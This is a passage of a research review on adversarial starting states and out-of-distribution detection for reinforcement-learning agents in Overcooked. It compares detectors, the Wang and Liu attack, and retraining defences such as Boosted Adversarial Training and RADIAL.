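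Prashant and colleagues also describe their detection rate as guaranteed. To detect a share 1 − δ of unfamiliar cases, they set the alarm threshold so that only a share δ of the errors in ordinary play fall below it. With δ = 0.05 and a single network, about 95% of ordinary transitions would set off the alarm. They reduce false alarms by using five networks and raising an alarm only if all five errors exceed the threshold, but they acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate still brings many. The guarantee requires unfamiliar states to produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones, which cannot be confirmed from recordings of ordinary play.

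In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues measured the trade-off between detection and false alarms for eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated moon landing. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the abnormal steps, even the detector that did best on average flagged 38% of normal ones. Some detectors' scores also drifted during normal episodes. One detector distinguished late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81 when there was no fault. A check at the start of an episode avoids this drift if it compares starting states only with other starting states.

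Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) reported better results a few months later in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten agents in each. The table gives some of the results. One environment was a small version of the game Breakout whose observations, like those in Overcooked, are grids of zeros and ones.

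| Detector | AUROC, all environments | AUROC, Breakout | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best transition detector | 0.958 | 0.909 | 12.8% | 11 |
| Ensemble of transition models | 0.917 | 0.805 | 22.0% | 13 |
| Distance from recorded states and actions | 0.862 | 0.878 | 35.0% | 60 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.788 | 32.9% | 31 |
| Mahalanobis distance, states only | 0.827 | 0.797 | 38.5% | 53 |
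| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.693 | 60.8% | 47 |

Each step of Breakout produced 1,600 binary values, too many for Mittag and colleagues to estimate a covariance matrix from the recorded episodes, so they randomly combined the values into 128 real numbers. A 5-by-5-cell kitchen has 650 inputs, so a defender might need to do the same there.

The best figures in the table probably do not apply to altered kitchens. The transition detectors check whether each new state follows from the last state and the agent's action. The faults in these tests included noisy or missing observations and actuators that repeated an old action, and they began a third of the way through the episode. But a dish that starts on the wrong counter does not change how the kitchen works, so a transition model could still predict every step correctly. To cover this gap, Mittag and colleagues included the detector that measures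 distance from recorded states and actions, but they did not test it on rearranged starting states.

Even with the best false-alarm rate, false alarms would far outnumber detected attacks if attacks were rare. If one start in 1,000 were hostile, a screen that catches 95% of hostile starts and flags 12.8% of normal ones would raise about 128 false alarms for each attack. An attacker who knew the screen could also search only among starts that do not trigger it. The faults in these studies were not chosen to evade detection, so their detection rates are weak evidence of how well a screen would resist such an attacker.

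Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) kept false alarms much lower in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. They tested partly in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that are more like the kitchen task than the moon landing task is. In one of these worlds, their main method raised false alarms at most 1% of the time, compared with 52% for an older detector. Its AUROC was 0.73 for a change that added lava and 0.94 for one that removed a door.

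The method uses a world model, which combines a memory of the episode with the current observation to estimate the present situation. Let q be this estimate, and let KL(q ‖ r) measure how much q differs from another estimate r. The method raises an alarm when the following condition fails:

KL(q ‖ memory only) ≤ KL(q ‖ neither) − KL(q ‖ observation only).

This rule does not need a hand-chosen threshold, but it may be unable to screen starting states. If the memory is empty before the first move, "memory only" is the same as "neither", and "observation only" is the same as q. Both sides of the condition are then equal, so it always holds, and the rule cannot raise an alarm until the game is under way, however strange the kitchen is.

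### Reachable but unfamiliar

Zollicoffer and colleagues also found that their detector could flag a state that the agent could have reached in training but rarely saw. In their grid world, the agent started on the left and passed through a door to a goal on the right. It could have turned round to look at the far side of the door, but this earned no reward, so it soon learned not to. When they later disabled the goal, the detector often flagged the view back through the door instead of the change to the goal, and its accuracy was 0.49. After they trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

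A state can be reachable under the environment's rules but unfamiliar to the agent, because familiarity depends on what the agent did in training. Suppose an agent leaves a dish on each of three particular unused counters in one game in 1,000, independently of the other two. Dishes would appear on all three together in about one game in a billion. Wang and Liu's agents originally trained for the equivalent of only 12,500 full games. Less orderly play early in training would make the combination more likely, but an agent could easily finish training without seeing it.

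## Measured damage in Overcooked, before and after retraining

Wang and Liu measured the return that trained agents lose in altered kitchens, then retrained the agents and measured again. They used six kitchens and two kinds of agent. Self-play agents learned by controlling both chefs, while the others learned through Fictitious Co-Play, a method from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021).

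Fictitious Co-Play first trains several self-play agents with different random seeds and saves copies of each at different stages of training. A new agent then trains with these copies as partners, so its partners range from unskilled to expert. When Strouse and colleagues left out the early copies, an agent paired with a model of human play delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. Strouse and colleagues used 32 self-play agents, while Wang and Liu used four. Both saved three copies of each, so Wang and Liu's agents trained with a much less varied set of partners.

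For each kitchen, they trained five agents of each kind for 10 million steps. The attack then used each agent's network to choose ten altered kitchens, each with at most three edits. For comparison, they drew 40 altered kitchens at random. They played 100 games of 800 steps from every start and averaged the scores over all starts and all five agents, so each average covers 5,000 games for the attack and 20,000 for the random starts.

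The attack lowered scores more than random edits did in every kitchen, and reduced the self-play agents' scores to almost zero in Double Counters and Matrix. The Fictitious Co-Play agents resisted it better. Wang and Liu show these first results only as a chart, but give exact numbers for a later round. For that round, the same agents had trained longer in the ordinary kitchen to make the comparison with the retrained agents fair.

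### How much of the damage needs an attacker

The table gives the average returns of these extra-trained agents, with standard errors. The last column is the drop in return caused by random edits divided by the drop caused by the attack. "Clear Div." is the paper's abbreviation.

| Kitchen | Agent | No edits | Random edits | Attack | Random fall as share of attack fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
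| Coordination Ring | Self-play | 341.8 | 88.4 ± 12.8 | 36.8 ± 6.3 | 83% |
| Cross | Self-play | 399.5 | 36.1 ± 8.2 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 92% |
| Double Rings | Self-play | 325.2 | 54.1 ± 8.4 | 39.4 ± 6.3 | 95% |
| Double Counters | Self-play | 304.7 | 29.8 ± 6.6 | 9.3 ± 2.6 | 93% |
| Matrix | Self-play | 320.6 | 46.9 ± 8.2 | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 88% |
| Clear Div. | Self-play | 549.5 | 23.5 ± 6.2 | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 97% |
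| Coordination Ring | Co-Play | 365.6 | 234.7 ± 13.9 | 121.3 ± 12.9 | 54% |
| Cross | Co-Play | 399.2 | 75.8 ± 11.0 | 19.4 ± 2.8 | 85% |
| Double Rings | Co-Play | 327.6 | 44.5 ± 6.9 | 37.7 ± 9.6 | 98% |
| Double Counters | Co-Play | 324.4 | 37.8 ± 6.6 | 6.6 ± 1.8 | 90% |
| Matrix | Co-Play | 307.6 | 16.8 ± 4.8 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 95% |
| Clear Div. | Co-Play | 631.0 | 45.6 ± 12.7 | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 94% |

The self-play agents on Cross delivered about 20 soups per game in the ordinary kitchen, at 20 points each. They delivered fewer than two per game with random edits, and about one every four games under attack. Random edits alone lowered the score by 363.4 points, or 92% of the 394.5 points lost under attack.

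Random clutter did more than 80% of the attack's damage in every case except the Fictitious Co-Play agents in Coordination Ring. For those agents, random clutter lowered the score by 131 points and the attack lowered it by 244, so choosing the objects carefully nearly doubled the damage. In the other kitchens, a person who put down three objects without a plan would usually do most of the harm that the attack does.

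In Double Rings, the attack may not have been any better than random edits. A difference between two averages could easily be chance if it is less than about twice their combined standard error, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the standard errors of the two averages. In Double Rings, the difference is 1.4 times the combined standard error for the self-play agents (14.7 / 10.5) and 0.6 times for the Fictitious Co-Play agents. In the other ten rows, it is at least 2.8 times. This test is rough because the same agents produced both averages, and Wang and Liu don't say whether the errors in their table describe variation between agents or between starts.

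These percentages also make the attack look weaker than it is. Random edits bring the self-play agents on Cross down to 36 points, and since a return cannot fall below zero, the attack can remove at most another 36. It removes 31, cutting deliveries to a seventh of their already low level, which is a large improvement for an attacker who wants no soup delivered at all. The random column is more important for judging the risk of accidents.

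Wang and Liu tested 40 random starts but only ten chosen ones, which doesn't bias the comparison because they report averages. Comparing the single worst starts would require equal numbers, since the worst of 40 random starts will usually be worse than the worst of ten. A very low average does limit the worst case, since if ten starts average 5 points, at least one of them gives 5 or less. The average of 121 for the Fictitious Co-Play agents in Coordination Ring is much less informative, because it could include a start from which the agents never deliver anything.

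The extra training seems to have made the Fictitious Co-Play agents less resistant. They still did better than the self-play agents with random edits in Coordination Ring and Cross, but elsewhere the differences were small, and in Matrix they did worse. Wang and Liu point out that the extra training was ordinary self-play, which may have made the two kinds of agent more alike.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found a similar effect on a larger scale. They trained agents in many different kitchens, then gave each agent 100 million more steps in a single one. The agents cooperated better in that kitchen but did worse in new ones. Further training in an agent's usual environment could therefore make it easier to attack while improving its ordinary scores.

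### Bad starts found against other agents

Wang and Liu also tested each agent on the 40 starts that the attack had found against the other four agents of the same kind. These did less damage than starts found against the agent itself, but consistently more than random ones. The scores appear only in the chart.

A saboteur without access to the target's network could therefore attack substitutes. But the substitutes in this test were unusually good because they had the same network design, training method, training length and kitchen as the target, and differed only in their random seeds. Starts found against self-play agents might work less well against Fictitious Co-Play agents, but the experiment did not test this.

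The starting states may transfer because agents that train in the same bare kitchen develop the same weaknesses, or because the chosen kitchens are harder for any agent. A tester could separate these explanations by running an agent that copes well with clutter from the transferred starts. If it also scored poorly, the difficulty of the kitchens would be a likely cause.

### Why training on bad starts can stall

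The obvious defence is to keep training the agent from the starts that defeat it. Wang and Liu expect this to fail when the attack is very effective, because reinforcement learning needs some reward.

If every game from a certain start scores zero, the critic soon learns to predict zero, and the result of every action then matches that prediction. PPO's updates no longer favour any action over another, so the agent would have to deliver a soup by chance before it could improve from that start.

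In Clear Div., the extra-trained self-play agents earned a reward about every 29 steps in the ordinary kitchen and about every 3,300 steps under attack. Small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, would make learning easier.

The hostile partner that Knott and colleagues describe would also keep an agent from learning, but in that case no policy could earn any reward. In a cluttered kitchen, a better policy could usually earn reward, but the agent doesn't find it.

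An agent trained on a mix of ordinary and bad starts would still earn some rewards and learn from its ordinary games, and some of that learning might help it with the bad starts. The argument that training would stall is therefore plausible but not conclusive, and Wang and Liu don't report fine-tuning trained agents on the mixed starts without any other help.

### Boosted Adversarial Training

The paper's own defence, Boosted Adversarial Training, first teaches the agent by imitation to keep cooking in altered kitchens, then returns to reinforcement learning. It uses ten altered starts per agent: the five the attack ranks highest and five random ones.

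For the imitation stage, Wang and Liu record 20 games (16,000 steps) in the ordinary kitchen. They estimate how each recorded state would have looked if the game had begun from an altered start. As in the surrogate score, they assume the added objects stay in place, so this stage needs no games in the altered kitchens.

A copy of the agent then trains on both sets of states. Let π and V be the old policy and critic, and π′ and V′ the new ones. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the probabilities q are from p. On the ordinary states, the copy minimises

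L₁ = KL( π(·|sᵃ, sᵉ) ‖ π′(·|sᵃ, sᵉ) ) + |V(sᵃ, sᵉ) − V′(sᵃ, sᵉ)|,

which keeps it close to the original agent. On the altered states ŝᵉ, it minimises

L₂ = KL( π_T(·|sᵃ, sᵉ) ‖ π′(·|sᵃ, ŝᵉ) ) + max( |V(sᵃ, sᵉ) − V′(sᵃ, ŝᵉ)| − α|V(sᵃ, sᵉ)|, 0 ).

The total is L₁ + βL₂, averaged over the recorded steps, with β = 1.

The first part of L₂ tells the agent to do roughly what it would have done without the clutter. The targets come from π_T, a softened version of the old policy. If z_a is the network's raw output for action a, then

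π_T(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T).

With T = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Wang and Liu use T = 1.5. If the old policy gives one of a chef's six actions a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.02 each, the softened targets are about 0.72 and 0.06.

The second part of L₂ does the same for the critic, but with some tolerance. With α = 0.05, if the old critic predicted 200 points, the new one can predict anything from 190 to 210 in the altered state without a penalty.

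Softening the targets matters because the old action is sometimes wrong in the altered kitchen, for example when the pot already contains onions. An agent that copied its old behaviour exactly would learn to ignore every change, including the ones that matter. With softened targets, the agent still gives other actions some probability, so it can try them during reinforcement learning.

Wang and Liu train the agent for 100 passes through the data and keep the version that did best on held-out states. This agent isn't yet robust, but it can deliver some soups in the altered kitchens, so it has rewards to learn from. They then train it with PPO for 8 million steps, starting games from the ordinary kitchen and the ten altered ones. The whole defence takes about as much computation as the original training.

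### Three other defences

Wang and Liu compare their method with extra training in the ordinary kitchen, with RADIAL, and with "diversified starts". The last of these trains self-play agents on the same mixture of ordinary and altered kitchens but omits the imitation stage.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, developed RADIAL to protect agents against small changes to their observations. At each step, the method passes a range of values through each layer of the network to calculate bounds on the agent's outputs for every input within ε of the real one. The PPO version uses these bounds to calculate a worst-case loss, taking the lowest probability the agent might have given an action that turned out well and the highest for one that turned out badly. Training on a mixture of this loss and the ordinary one makes good actions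 likely, and bad ones unlikely, for all the nearby inputs.

Adding an onion changes the observation by far more than 1/255, but raising ε to 1 would not help. The bounds would then cover kitchens with any number of objects, as well as meaningless inputs such as a third of an onion, and no useful policy takes the same action in all of them.

Two later papers give further reasons for caution about RADIAL as a baseline. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports that the original RADIAL code uses a different loss from the one in the RADIAL paper, so results may depend on which version is used. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that ordinary agents could cope better than RADIAL-trained ones with changes in brightness, contrast and rotation, so protection against one kind of change evidently does not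 guarantee protection against others.

### What retraining achieved

The next table gives the average returns under attack. "Retrained" means Boosted Adversarial Training.

| Kitchen | Extra self-play | RADIAL | Diversified starts | Retrained self-play | Retrained Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 36.8 ± 6.3 | 103.1 ± 9.1 | 221.1 ± 11.2 | 197.2 ± 10.9 | 308.6 ± 12.3 |
| Cross | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 51.1 ± 7.2 | 90.8 ± 7.8 | 196.3 ± 16.1 | 206.3 ± 10.1 |
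| Double Rings | 39.4 ± 6.3 | 15.1 ± 2.8 | 153.7 ± 14.0 | 138.0 ± 14.7 | 178.9 ± 12.3 |
| Double Counters | 9.3 ± 2.6 | 53.3 ± 7.3 | 88.4 ± 6.6 | 98.5 ± 11.8 | 120.7 ± 13.0 |
| Matrix | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 14.7 ± 3.7 | 106.1 ± 8.2 | 107.6 ± 12.3 | 58.3 ± 9.3 |
| Clear Div. | 4.9 ± 1.0 | 25.3 ± 5.6 | 114.1 ± 16.2 | 247.8 ± 15.3 | 289.4 ± 24.3 |

Both methods that train in altered kitchens helped a great deal. On Cross, retraining raised the self-play agents' output from one soup every four games to nearly ten per game. But the retrained self-play agents still lost 47% to 72% of their ordinary return when attacked, and the retrained Fictitious Co-Play agents lost 32% to 83%.

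It is much less clear that the imitation stage was responsible. Among self-play agents, Boosted Adversarial Training clearly beat diversified starts under attack only in Cross and Clear Div. The two methods scored about the same in Double Counters and Matrix. Diversified starts scored higher in Coordination Ring and Double Rings, but the differences could be due to chance. The retrained Fictitious Co-Play agents did best in five kitchens, but in Matrix they scored 58.3 under attack, compared with 106.1 for diversified starts.

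With random edits, retrained self-play agents scored higher than agents with diversified starts in all six kitchens. Again, the advantage was large only in Cross (279.4 against 173.3) and Clear Div. (364.9 against 242.7).

The amount of training may explain some of this advantage. The retrained agents had 10 million steps of ordinary training and then 8 million more. Wang and Liu don't give the number of steps for diversified starts, which they appear to have applied from the beginning of training. A fairer test would use the same total number of steps for both methods. It would also fine-tune some trained agents on the mixed starts without the imitation stage. If those agents stalled, this would confirm that imitation is needed. The practical advantage of Boosted Adversarial Training is that a developer can apply it to an existing agent.

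RADIAL helped in some kitchens, but under attack it always did much worse than both of these methods, and in Double Rings it did worse than extra training. Its agents also scored 20% to 45% lower than extra-trained self-play agents in the ordinary kitchens.

#### Better scores in the ordinary kitchen

The retrained agents also improved in the ordinary kitchen. They scored higher than extra-trained agents of the same kind in all twelve comparisons, six of them by more than two combined standard errors. In Cross, for example, self-play agents rose from 399.5 to 459.7. The extra-trained agents had therefore converged on a routine well short of the best possible. Training in altered kitchens may have led agents to replace such routines with better ones.

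Earlier work on varied starts found mixed effects on ordinary performance. Knott and colleagues started training games from states recorded while two people played together. The agents then passed more of the hand-written robustness tests, but their return with unfamiliar partners either stayed the same or fell, depending on the partners they had trained with. When Gessler and colleagues varied the starting states, agents' scores with their own training partners rose from 214 to 269 in Coordination Ring and from 163 to 184 in Counter Circuit, but hardly changed in the other three kitchens.

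#### How much of the loss was avoidable

Wang and Liu do not report the best achievable return from any altered kitchen, but the defended agents' scores again put a lower limit on it. Subtracting the extra-trained self-play agents' average extends the bound on average regret from Cross to every kitchen:

| Kitchen | Best average from random starts | Extra self-play | Regret of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
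| Coordination Ring | 389.8 | 88.4 | 301 |
| Cross | 333.8 | 36.1 | 298 |
| Double Rings | 219.2 | 54.1 | 165 |
| Double Counters | 180.6 | 29.8 | 151 |
| Matrix | 209.3 | 46.9 | 162 |
| Clear Div. | 467.7 | 23.5 | 444 |

Much of the damage from random clutter was therefore avoidable in every kitchen. In Double Counters, though, even the best agents scored 180.6 with random edits, compared with 352.8 without them. As in Matrix, a planner that searched for the best play from each start could show how much of that gap arises because the edits make the kitchen harder.

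The same subtraction doesn't work for the attack columns, because each agent may have faced a different set of ten starts.

### Did the attack adapt to the retrained agents?

An attacker facing a retrained agent would search again for weaknesses. Wang and Liu write that the evaluation settings "remain the same throughout the experiment", which could mean that they repeated the attack on each retrained agent or that they reused the old starting states.

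The attack selects ten starts, and the defence trains on the top five. If the same ten starts were reused to test the defence, half of them would have been in the training set, and the results would overstate the defence's effect.

The scores suggest a new search, but don't prove it. In every kitchen, retrained agents scored lower under attack than with random edits, which would be odd, though possible, if they had practised on half of the attack starts. On Cross, retrained self-play agents averaged 279.4 with random edits and 196.3 under attack. They would also average 196.3 if they scored 279.4 on the five familiar starts and about 113 on the other five.

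Even a repeated attack might underestimate the remaining weakness, because it relies on gradients. RADIAL trains a network to respond little to tiny input changes, which can make its gradients less informative about large ones. In Cross, the RADIAL agents scored 51.1 under attack and 47.9 with random edits, so the attack did no more damage than random edits. The agents may have had no especially bad starts left, or the attack may have failed to find them. Running the network directly on the altered inputs, or playing games from many starts, would avoid the reliance on gradients.

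New opponents still beat KataGo after its retraining, so a convincing test of a retrained Overcooked agent would include a new search for adversarial starting states, using several methods, and would report the worst state found.

### Later tests of robustness

Wang and Liu tested only one game, and later studies of Overcooked have addressed different questions instead of repeating their experiment. Several of these studies change the whole kitchen. Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens by moving walls, pots, dispensers and serving areas. They trained every kind of agent for 3 billion steps, 300 times as many as Wang and Liu's agents were originally trained for. Agents trained in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play, or with a newer method called E3T, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. Agents trained across many kitchens did much better,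 even though each had trained only with itself as a partner.

This is a much larger change than three stray objects, but the likely cause is similar. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in a single kitchen learn sequences such as moving to a particular cell and interacting, instead of the general steps of cooking. If the kitchen never changes, neither varied partners nor much more training corrects this.

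*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* trains a group of partners across many kitchens, then trains a new agent with those partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state. In 100 new kitchens, it scored higher than agents trained with varied kitchens alone, while five methods that train in a single kitchen failed. In games with 73 people, it earned the highest average return.

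That paper models the kitchens as having the same rules and rewards and differing only in their starting-state distributions. Training across kitchens is therefore a broad version of diversified starts, and a promising defence. But an agent trained on different arrangements of pots and dispensers might learn to cook in any tidy kitchen and still fail when dishes have been left on the counters.

Other tests disturb the game after it begins. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) adds noise to the partner's actions in Overcooked, measures what fraction of the original score remains, and finds that policies trained to avoid risk keep more of it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing starting states. Across 18 tasks, it disturbs agents' observations,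 actions or environment, then begins a new episode from the state the agents end up in. The disturbance produces these starting states, so they are reachable, but an attacker would search for the most harmful ones.

It is also uncertain how well the results for small PPO networks apply to newer kinds of agent. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had large language models write, test and revise cooking agents that were ordinary computer programs. They used OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game in which chefs see only part of the kitchen. In one of its kitchens, self-play agents averaged 172 points with their training partners and 36 with strangers. Diversified starts raised the score with strangers to 112, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 196. The programs also cooperated best with strangers in the other five kitchens.

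In some of those kitchens, diversified starts hardly helped. In one, they didn't help because the chefs also had to agree on how to share information. Chefs trained there by ordinary self-play scored an average of −12 with unfamiliar partners, and those trained with diversified starts scored −16. A program written by a language model may be less sensitive to clutter than a neural network, since a rule such as "fetch the nearest onion" does not depend on whether a dish is in the corner. Perhaps for this reason, the hand-written planner that Knott and colleagues tested coped well with unusual kitchens. But Chirra and colleagues' scores measure cooperation with unfamiliar partners, so they are only indirect evidence about rearranged starts.
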